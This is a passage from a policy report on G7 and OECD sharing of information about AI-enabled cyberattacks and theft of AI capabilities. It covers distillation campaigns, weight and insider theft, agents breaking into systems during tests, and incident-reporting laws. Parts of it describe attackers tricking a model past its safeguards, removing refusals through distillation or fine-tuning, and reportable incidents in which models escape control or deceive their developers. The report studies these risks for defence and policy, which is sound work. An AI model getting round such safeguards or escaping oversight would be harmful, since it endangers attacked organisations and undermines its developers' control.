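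Once investigators know where the agent came from, the cases have little in common. After a test incident, the responsible organisation is known and usually wants to help. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, credited OpenAI's cooperation, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The two companies arranged that cooperation without a G7 meeting. Test incidents call for better controls on the tester's side, not attribution or sanctions. AISI, for instance, is restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

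The developer will also probably share less when its own test has caused the break-in, because it may face lawsuits and new laws and its lawyers are likely to advise caution. It has good reasons to share what it knows about someone else's attack. If the same officials discussed both kinds of incident in one meeting, developers might become more guarded about attacks by others, where they are most useful.

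The Paris declaration's signatories grouped cyber incidents with AI control incidents when they called for timely sharing, according to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Grouping them works for the first alert, but they would be better analysed separately, with the test incidents going to the International Network, whose members run such tests themselves. AISI would then be partly judging its own work, so outsiders should take part. AISI has said it intends to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review its July incident.

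The incident report form should therefore include a question about who directed the agent, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The OECD's incident monitor lacks this question, and its software described the AI systems in one entry as "malfunctioning or being misused", which covers nearly every way an agent can cause harm.

### A workable session

No government has published a design, so the following is only a sketch. It borrows from arrangements that the G7 has already tried.

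| Element | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|
| Place | Part of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, with two members as permanent leads |
| Participants | Two incident investigators from each national agency and from the EU; developers and cloud companies for half of each meeting |
| Frequency | Four meetings a year, three of them online, with alerts in between |
| Inputs | One recent case from each government and the EU per meeting, without the victim's name |
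| Outputs | Updated indicators, a common incident form, and a tested list of contacts |
| Review | A public report after one year, with the option of closing the session |

Appointing two countries as permanent leads would protect the session from changes of presidency. Italy and Germany filled this role for the software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. At least one of the leads should have an AI developer on its territory. The American presidency in 2027 need not be an obstacle, since the FBI already publishes the kind of indicators the session would need.

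Companies should attend only half of each meeting, because agencies will want to discuss some cases without them, including cases in which a company responded badly. The sessions should include cloud companies as well as AI developers, since attackers who run open models often need to rent computers. They should also include competitors of the largest developers, or a few firms could use the sessions to influence their regulators in private.

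If each of eight participants brought one case to each of four meetings, the sessions would cover 32 cases a year. That is too few for reliable statistics but enough to show whether the same methods appear in several countries. Requiring every participant to bring a case matters more than the number of cases, because if several learn from the others without contributing, the rest will soon stop bringing anything valuable. An agency without a recent case could submit honeypot data instead. Some agencies would still have to remove details that national law bars them from sharing.

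The first meeting could work through the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic would present what it knew in September 2025, each agency would say when it learned of the campaign, and they would all fill in the common form together. If they could not reconstruct a year-old, widely published case, they would learn with little effort which rules were missing.

After a year, governments should judge the session by how many intrusions participants found because of each other's information. Each agency could count these without naming victims. A second measure is lead time, the number of days between an alert in the session and the first public report of the same activity. For GTG-1002, it could have been as much as eight weeks. The session's leads could also test the company contacts with unannounced calls.

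Finding three intrusions in different countries, with a typical lead time of two weeks, would be a good result for such a small effort. If the participants find none and the alerts mostly repeat what companies have already published, the members should close the session and move its staff to the agencies that help organisations fix known weaknesses.

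## The case for standing sessions on the theft of AI capabilities

Every G7 government wants to stop attacks by AI agents. They are more divided over capability theft, because the term covers both breaking into a company's servers and distillation, which many researchers regard as ordinary practice. American companies and agencies spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Neither the G7 nor the OECD appears to have held a meeting on the subject.

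### Four ways to take a capability

| Route | What the taker gets | What the taker does not get | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The complete model, to run on any suitable computers | The developer's monitoring systems and later versions | The developer and its data centres |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | The original weights, or skills that the questions did not cover | The developer, in logs spread over many accounts |
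| Trade secrets from an insider | Knowledge of how to build or train a model | A finished model | The insider's employer |
| Stolen or resold access | Use of the model until someone closes the account | A model to keep | The developer, the reseller and payment companies |

Stealing a model's weights would probably do the most damage, but there is less public evidence of this than of the other routes. No leading developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a current frontier model. The known losses are leaks of files that the developer had shared. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier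 models in 2025 by the advanced hacking groups it tracks, though this does not rule out a theft that went undetected.

A San Francisco jury confirmed one case of insider theft in January 2026, when it convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The US Justice Department had indicted him in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer. They would have helped a rival build a data centre for training models, but they did not contain a model.

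Access to a model is the easiest thing to steal, though the thief also loses it the fastest. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in the spring that Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to Mythos. An intruder loses such access once Anthropic closes the account, but a few hours could be enough to find a flaw in someone's software. Access also supports distillation, since a company that cannot buy a model's answers openly can buy them from a reseller and train its own model on them.

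### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers collect 50,000 programming problems and send them to a stronger model, the teacher. They run the repaired programs, discard the answers that fail and train their own model, the student, on the rest. At each point in an answer, the student gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the piece the teacher chose. After many adjustments, the student tends to solve similar problems as the teacher would. The engineers then test it and write new questions on the subjects where it still fails.

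The teacher can also grade the student's answers, which lets the student learn by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which teaches a student how to reach the answer as well as what it is. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. On a test of repairing real software, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but does not prevent it.

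AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing so. But Anthropic and Google object when others distil their models in breach of the terms of service.

A provider has trouble telling a distiller from a busy customer. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of ordinary work. Individual requests also look harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns only when it saw variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent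 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic published its account on 23 February and attributed the campaigns to three Chinese developers. It linked more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, only about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, on account data that matched particular employees and in some cases on what other companies had seen. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

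OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier. In a memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and of using new methods to hide this, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Press reports on the memo don't give the number of accounts or requests involved. On the same day as the memo, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without singling out China.

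In a White House memo on 23 April, the US government also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The memo named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill does not appear to have become law.

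The most detailed official text is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The American agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the companies that Anthropic had accused, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlighted that the agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

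The advisory contains some odd details. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had made free for anyone to download. Neither detail disproves the campaigns, which Anthropic had documented separately, but both make the advisory less reliable as a record of which models were used to train which.

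China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander".

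None of the six companies appears to have published a detailed reply to the American advisory. DeepSeek did answer an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web could have included AI-written text.

### How much the copiers gained

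Even those who want action disagree about whether distillation brings lasting gains. Michael Kratsios, who signed the White House memo, argued that copied abilities may not last as developers get better at blocking distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

Research supports part of both views. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human judges at first, but had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. DeepSeek's own R1 paper reports better results. The company used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into a smaller model, which then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared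 with 47% for a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error alone. If a few hundred thousand good examples can help that much, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have been very valuable, while DeepSeek's 150,000 probably mattered much less unless it chose them unusually well.

In October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. Six weeks later an unnamed source told Reuters that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because of such safeguards (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Yet on 23 November Z.AI released a new model, built on one it already had, and said the model matched much larger ones. Moonshot was more worried about computing power. It expected the time between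 major releases to double to a year or more if a new American rule cut off its access to chips in overseas data centres.

Distillation thus seems to save these companies time and money without being their only source of progress. The agencies' word "core" is stronger than the public evidence supports.

### The link to cyberattacks

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but distillation can easily fail to pass this training on to the student model. A distiller collects useful answers and discards refusals, so the student sees few examples of refusal. A developer's other protections, such as software that watches for attacks and staff who close accounts, are not part of the model, so distillation cannot copy them. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that capabilities transfer to the student but the associated safeguards do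 not (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Just Security was more cautious, writing that research "suggests" distillation can erode a model's safety training.

Whoever copies the model may then release the student as an open-weight model, which no developer can monitor. Anthropic could not have detected the GTG-1002 campaign if the attackers had run a copy of Claude on rented computers.

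The argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each. The campaigns are well documented. The evidence that they transferred hacking skills comes mainly from Anthropic, which wrote that Z.AI had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Chinese military researchers have also used the outputs of American models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, of more than 80 papers and patents. The review shows military interest but does not document an attack. No public report appears to trace a particular intrusion to an ability that the attackers' model gained through distillation. The NCSC found that some attackers use cheap open models, but not that those models got their hacking skills from American ones.

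Distillation is also only one way for attackers to get around safeguards. They can strip the refusals from any open-weight model, or trick the original model, as the GTG-1002 group did. Stopping all unauthorised distillation would probably delay the spread of hacking skills by some months but would not end it. The delay would give defenders time to fix flaws.

Stolen weights would be a more direct danger. The thief would immediately have the developer's best model, even if it was too dangerous to release, and could remove its refusals with a little more training.

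### What the G7 and the OECD have written

In their Evian statement, the G7 leaders touched on the subject only when they said they wanted to address "the risk of technology leakage", in a sentence about supply chains and critical technologies that does not mention AI. The passage on frontier models, two paragraphs later, does not mention theft. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should protect their model weights and guard against insiders, which covers two of the four routes. Someone distilling a model uses the same interface as paying customers, so a company could follow that advice fully and still have its capabilities copied.

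The United States has pursued the matter by other means. The State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments, according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for information sharing with "allied nations", but no allied agency signed the advisory.

### What companies already share

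Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which only members receive. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists them as weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around safeguards; threats, including the identity of attackers and the traces they leave; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at offensive hacking.

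In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation through the forum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. This makes sense because a reseller that loses its accounts with one provider will try the next. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, welcomed the exchange but thought it would need more explicit government oversight.

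Meserole preferred strengthening such channels to creating new ones, arguing that existing relationships work faster. He also told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to exchange. All six members of the forum are American, so it does not cover Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Distillers who find the American providers well guarded can turn to Mistral and Cohere, or to the many cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models.

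### What a session could add

The most immediate benefit would be common checks on accounts. A reseller may register a company in one country, pay with cards from a second and rent servers in a third. Each provider now sets its own requirements for proof of identity, and the least careful one attracts the resellers. Guarding a model well is also expensive. According to 许, Anthropic said that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, and that it is easier for a company to do nothing. If G7 governments agreed on a minimum check for customers who buy very large volumes, a careful provider would lose less business to careless ones. Attackers who use AI agents also buy from illegal resellers, so the same checks would make it harder for them to get access.

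A second task would be to set security levels for weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the RAND research institute, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposes five levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the best-resourced state hackers. At a session, governments could agree which level a model needs once it can, for example, break into a defended network without human help. This is a matter for several governments because American developers also run their models in data centres in Europe and Japan, where copies of the weights have to be protected under local law.

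The participants could also issue joint warnings. If British, French and Japanese analysts had checked the September advisory before publication, they might have noticed that some of its dates did not fit. A warning checked by several countries would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American trade complaint.

The strongest objection to standing sessions is that companies may be solving the problem themselves. Anthropic made its large reduction within months, without a G7 meeting. But that figure covers only Anthropic's own service, and the company warned that attackers will switch to less protected models. A session would be useful mainly for providers outside the forum.

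### Who would benefit

Countries with leading developers lose money and influence when someone copies their models, but other countries may gain. According to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, Chinese developers often publish their models' weights and charge much less than their competitors, and by March 2026 others had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. An Italian manufacturer that runs one of these models pays nothing to the original developer. Italy's government has little reason to help an American company keep prices up, particularly after the dispute over access to Anthropic's models in June. Chen and Li also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. British officials could reasonably ask why they should help guard a model they are not allowed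 to examine.

American opinion is divided too. Nearly 200 start-ups asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. The White House accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model but continued to defend open-weight models in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

Governments of countries without leading AI developers still have reasons to attend. Their hospitals and banks would be among the targets if someone stole a model that is good at hacking, and their own start-ups may one day have model weights worth stealing. They could also make their help conditional on access to the best models for defence.

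Another difficulty is that distillation is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks a contract with Anthropic, which is normally a matter for a civil court. Calling this theft is also awkward because the developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's claim of intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position".

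A session could avoid most of this argument by concentrating on how the copier gained access to the model. Opening thousands of accounts under false names or paying with stolen cards is fraud in every G7 country, whatever the customer does with the model's answers. This focus would rightly exclude a company that distils openly from its own paid account, since that is a dispute between two businesses.

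The risk of protecting incumbents is harder to remove. A few large companies would tell governments and each other which customers look suspicious. A provider's terms may forbid customers to build competing models, so a French start-up could be put on the same list as a reseller of stolen access. Distillation also keeps prices down by letting smaller developers catch up. The companies can reply that they lose customers to copies made at their expense and will invest less in new models if this continues. Governments could limit the risk by inviting a competition authority to the meetings. Companies would exchange the technical traces of fraudulent accounts, and each would decide for itself whom to serve.

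Researchers have reason to worry as well. In 2023 a Stanford University team built Alpaca, an early open model that many academics studied, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's new filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but at that rate a provider with ten million requests a day could still block up to 10,000 legitimate ones. The September advisory goes further and recommends that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. A hospital's security team that checks thousands of similar files for flaws may look much like a distiller. If the provider misjudges the team and quietly makes its answers worse, the team could miss a flaw without learning why. Blocking users openly and letting them appeal would be much safer, even though real distillers would also learn they had been caught.

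### A narrower session

The case for a session on theft is weaker than for one on AI agents, because the link to actual attacks is less certain, the companies already have a channel, and the participants' interests conflict. A reasonable start would be one day twice a year, attached to the session on agents, with an agenda limited to stolen weights, insiders and fraudulent access. The session would cover distillation only where someone used false identities or stolen accounts to carry it out.

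The sessions should bring together security chiefs from AI developers and cloud companies, including some from outside the United States, and officials who investigate espionage and fraud. A competition official and an academic researcher should attend whenever companies discuss customers. Because China would not attend, the members should send an accused company the main evidence and publish its reply with any joint warning. This would take little effort and would expose weak evidence before a critic did.

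The first task could be a test on resellers. One provider would share the traces of a reseller network it had already banned, and the others would search their own records for matching accounts. After a month they would report how many they had found and how many of those belonged to legitimate customers. If the providers outside the Frontier Model Forum found nothing, governments could leave account fraud to the companies and use the second meeting to discuss protecting model weights.

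## What the forums have in common and what stops them sharing information

The table is based on the forums' public documents, so it may miss information that some of them exchange in private. Operational data means details a defender can act on at once, such as an attacker's internet addresses.

| Forum | Members | Meetings | Output on AI and cyberattacks | Do AI companies take part? | Can members exchange operational data? |
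|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and the EU | Two planned for 2026 | SBOM for AI, one paragraph in a declaration | No | No public channel |
| Five Eyes agencies | Agencies of five countries | No public schedule | Guidance on AI agents, a warning to executives | No | Yes, in secret |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial authorities | No public schedule | Statement on AI, two general exercises | No | No public channel |
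| G7 leaders | Heads of government and the EU | Once a year | Requests to other groups | As guests | No |
| G7 digital ministers | Digital ministries and the EU | Twice in 2026 | A declaration and a chair's statement | No | No |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Diplomats | No public schedule | Nothing public on AI | No | Diplomatic contacts only |
| OECD working parties | About forty countries | Regular sessions | Principles, incident records, company reports | In expert groups and as commenters | No |

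None of the G7's cyber groups includes AI developers, and no government belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, where developers exchange threat data. Industry is also planning its own new channels. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip maker NVIDIA, announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

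No forum in the table appears to have published the technical traces of any AI-enabled attack. The most precise G7 text, the SBOM for AI, could be written without evidence from a victim.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Anyone who sends data about an attack needs to tell the recipients what they may do with it. Most cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

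| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose an AI developer discovers that an agent is breaking into French hospitals and alerts ANSSI. If the developer marks the alert AMBER+STRICT, ANSSI's analysts can study it but cannot warn the hospitals. AMBER lets them warn the hospitals, because the organisations that a national agency serves count as its clients. Japan's cybersecurity agency is not a client, so ANSSI would need the developer's permission to share the alert with it. If the alert were marked GREEN, ANSSI could share it with the Japanese agency immediately, but many more people would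 see it, and one of them might leak it to the attackers.

A cautious company is likely to choose AMBER, which in practice prevents the message from being shared with other countries. The G7 agencies could solve this by agreeing with developers in advance that any agency that receives an AMBER alert may share it with the others.

The protocol is not legally binding, so if a recipient breaks the rules, the sender can do little except stop sending it information. The labels also do not override laws that require disclosure, and governments do not use them in place of classification.

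### Classified information

When one government gives another a secret, the agency that supplied it normally keeps control over who else may see it. If Britain shows France an intercepted message about a planned attack, France has to ask Britain before telling Italy. The rule protects sources, since the wording of a message can reveal who intercepted it and how, but a warning for seven countries may then need several rounds of permission.

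Even close allies doubt each other's ability to keep secrets. In August 2023 The Washington Post reported that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks in 2020. It also reported that the US defence secretary later told Japan that closer data sharing could slow if Japan did not secure its networks better. Japan has since passed a law on security clearances for people who handle sensitive economic information, including company employees.

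A quicker remedy is to write a second version of the warning that leaves out the source and keeps what defenders need. The Five Eyes agencies published such a warning in May 2023 about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American infrastructure. It listed commands the hackers had typed, so that any company could search for those commands.

Classification should be less of an obstacle to sharing evidence from AI companies, because that evidence isn't classified when a company finds it. A developer could send it to several governments on the same day, before any of them classifies it. CNAS (2026) cited the GTG-1002 campaign to argue that sharing between AI companies and government is essential.

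### Liability and competition law

When a company reports an attack, customers may use its description of what went wrong in a lawsuit, and a regulator may open an investigation. If rival companies exchange information about suspicious customers, a competition authority may suspect them of agreeing on whom to serve.

The main American remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows companies to share signs of an attack and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government, and protects them from certain lawsuits when they do. It also contains an antitrust exemption. Under a law approved in September, the act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

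Congress has renewed the act through short extensions, and it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Most of the time between Anthropic's discovery of GTG-1002 and its public report fell within that lapse, though nothing public suggests that the lapse delayed the company. FDD (2026) called for a long-term renewal in February 2026, when the act had been extended once and a second extension was before Congress.

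Another gap in the act for the G7 is that its definition of the parties a company may share with leaves out foreign governments. An American developer that warns ANSSI directly doesn't break this law, but it cannot rely on the act's protection either. The simplest route is to tell an American agency and hope that it passes the warning on.

A recent change in Washington shows that companies value legal protection when they share information. The Department of Homeland Security used to meet infrastructure companies in a council called CIPAC, where they could discuss incidents with some protection from antitrust and regulatory action. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, lacks that protection, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* from Health-ISAC, the health sector's information sharing centre. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security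 officer, said industry leaders had relied on the old protections to speak candidly.

On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, EconoTimes wrote, citing Reuters. The task force did not adopt a rule.

Competition law is probably the easier of the two obstacles to address. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The other G7 competition authorities could issue a similar joint statement for AI developers, with examples of the information developers may exchange.

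### Commercial secrecy

Companies also keep quiet about attacks for ordinary business reasons. Reporting an attack may put off customers, show competitors how a product works, or show attackers what the company can detect.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. According to a New York Times report that revealed the breach in July 2024, executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government. They may have been right about him, but an agency that had seen similar break-ins at other developers would have been better able to judge.

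Public reports also leave out useful details. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise developers for naming a product, such as Claude Code, but not the model version the attackers used. Without the version, other security teams have more trouble working out which behaviour to look for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also note that Anthropic did not explain how it measured AI's share of the work in GTG-1002, or whether it had counted the effort of building the attack software.

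The usual remedy is an intermediary that removes the company's name before passing the data on. The North American electricity industry has gone further with a programme called CRISP, in which participating utilities install a device that automatically sends records of their network traffic to a central team of analysts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the programme covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, and they suggest testing a similar system for AI companies. Utilities compete with each other much less than AI developers do, so the developers would probably agree to share less.

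### Privacy law and user logs

The best evidence of an AI-enabled attack is often the attacker's conversation with the model. The developer may not know at first whether the account belongs to a criminal or a security tester. The conversation may also contain stolen data, such as a hospital's patient list. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that regulators may treat logs of these conversations as personal data. They also think users' privacy concerns would make companies more reluctant to share logs with a government-run centre.

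The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to share data for security purposes and recognises network security as a legitimate interest. A company still has to limit the data to what is necessary and needs a legal basis for sending it outside the EU. Its lawyers may take days to settle these questions, while an AI agent can break into a network in a few hours.

Investigators have already lost a useful source of information because of caution about the GDPR. Until May 2018, anyone could look up who had registered an internet domain. When the regulation took effect, the organisation that coordinates domain names allowed companies to hide most registrants' names, including those of people outside Europe. Security researchers complained that they could no longer easily link one malicious website to others with the same owner.

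The most practical remedy is for developers to share only the attacker's internet addresses, the times of the requests and a description of the method, and to withhold the conversation itself. Investigators who need the conversation can ask for it through legal channels. Since 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British investigators order data on serious crimes directly from American companies, without going through the American courts. Most other G7 countries still rely on slower requests between governments.

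### No permanent G7 staff

Sharing alerts requires staff who can respond at night, check each alert, store it securely and still know a year later who was allowed to see it. The G7 has no staff for this, and the records would have to move to another government's computer systems each January, when the presidency changes.

In 1997 the G7 countries and Russia, then meeting as the G8, solved part of this problem by setting up a network of contact points for computer crime that police can reach at any hour. An investigator in one country can ask another to have a company preserve data before it disappears, and send the formal legal request later. The network still exists and has grown far beyond the G7. It has lasted partly because each country staffs its own contact point and keeps its own evidence, so the network needs very little central administration.

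The cybersecurity agencies could do the same with threat data. Many of them already use MISP, free software for exchanging signs of attacks. Each agency runs its own server and decides which entries the others can copy. The G7 would still need a few staff to agree on formats and remove outdated entries. One or two members could provide these staff for several years at a time.

### One theft under three sets of rules

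New laws require AI developers to report some incidents to governments, but voluntary sharing still matters. A worked example shows that a foreign partner would learn little through these laws.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, a large Californian developer discovers that someone has used an AI agent to break into its servers and copy the weights of its best model. The company also operates in New York and sells the model in Europe. On 20 March, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital in Osaka, and a patient dies. On 22 March, the developer confirms that the criminals used its model.

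The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company doesn't have to report anything on 1 March. The three other kinds of incident don't apply either. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. A cyberattack counts towards this only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The second is a model escaping control and causing death or injury, and the third is a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way.

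The patient's death probably changes this, although a lawyer could argue about whether the death "results" from the theft or from the later attack. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident, until 6 April, to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The form has to cover only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

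New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the developer to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. In the example, the developer must report by 25 March to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

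Both states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the criminals are threatening more hospitals, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 23 March. But read literally, the rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, and the theft does not count as one on 1 March, when a warning would be most useful.

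The EU defines incidents more widely. *Article 55* of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Act Incident Notification* points out that this definition fits general-purpose models poorly. For example, a thief can copy a file without making an AI system malfunction.

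The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills the gap for companies that sign it. It counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must first report within five days. The developer would therefore report by 6 March, two weeks before the attack in Osaka. Deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the chain of events and the root cause, so they are much more informative than California's four items.

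| | California | New York | EU, for a company that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Report by 6 March |
| After the death | Report by 6 April | Report by 25 March | Update to the earlier report |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
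| Who else may see it | State bodies and the federal government | "Other governmental entities" | Depends on the AI Office and national authorities |

The Code is voluntary, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused and is not bound by the Code's fixed deadlines, but it still has to follow Article 55. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

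Japan, where the patient died, might learn nothing from any of these reports. California's officials may share a report with the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's law does not rule out sharing with a foreign government, but leaves that decision to the office. In Europe, the French, German and Italian authorities are the most likely to hear about the theft, and Japan would depend on one of them or the AI Office to pass the information on. California will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Many months after the attack, a Japanese official could read in them that one theft of weights had occurred.

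The New York law could help because it requires each large developer to name three contacts who will answer questions from the office "or other governmental entities" about the law. The office will not publish their names, but it could share them with the agencies that need to reach a developer quickly.

The hospital may be a faster source of information than the developer. If the criminals had attacked a hospital in Germany, EU cybersecurity law would have required the hospital to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The authorities would then have had to inform other affected EU countries and ENISA. These reports go to the kind of agency that belongs to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, whereas the developers' reports go to an emergency office, a financial regulator and an AI regulator.

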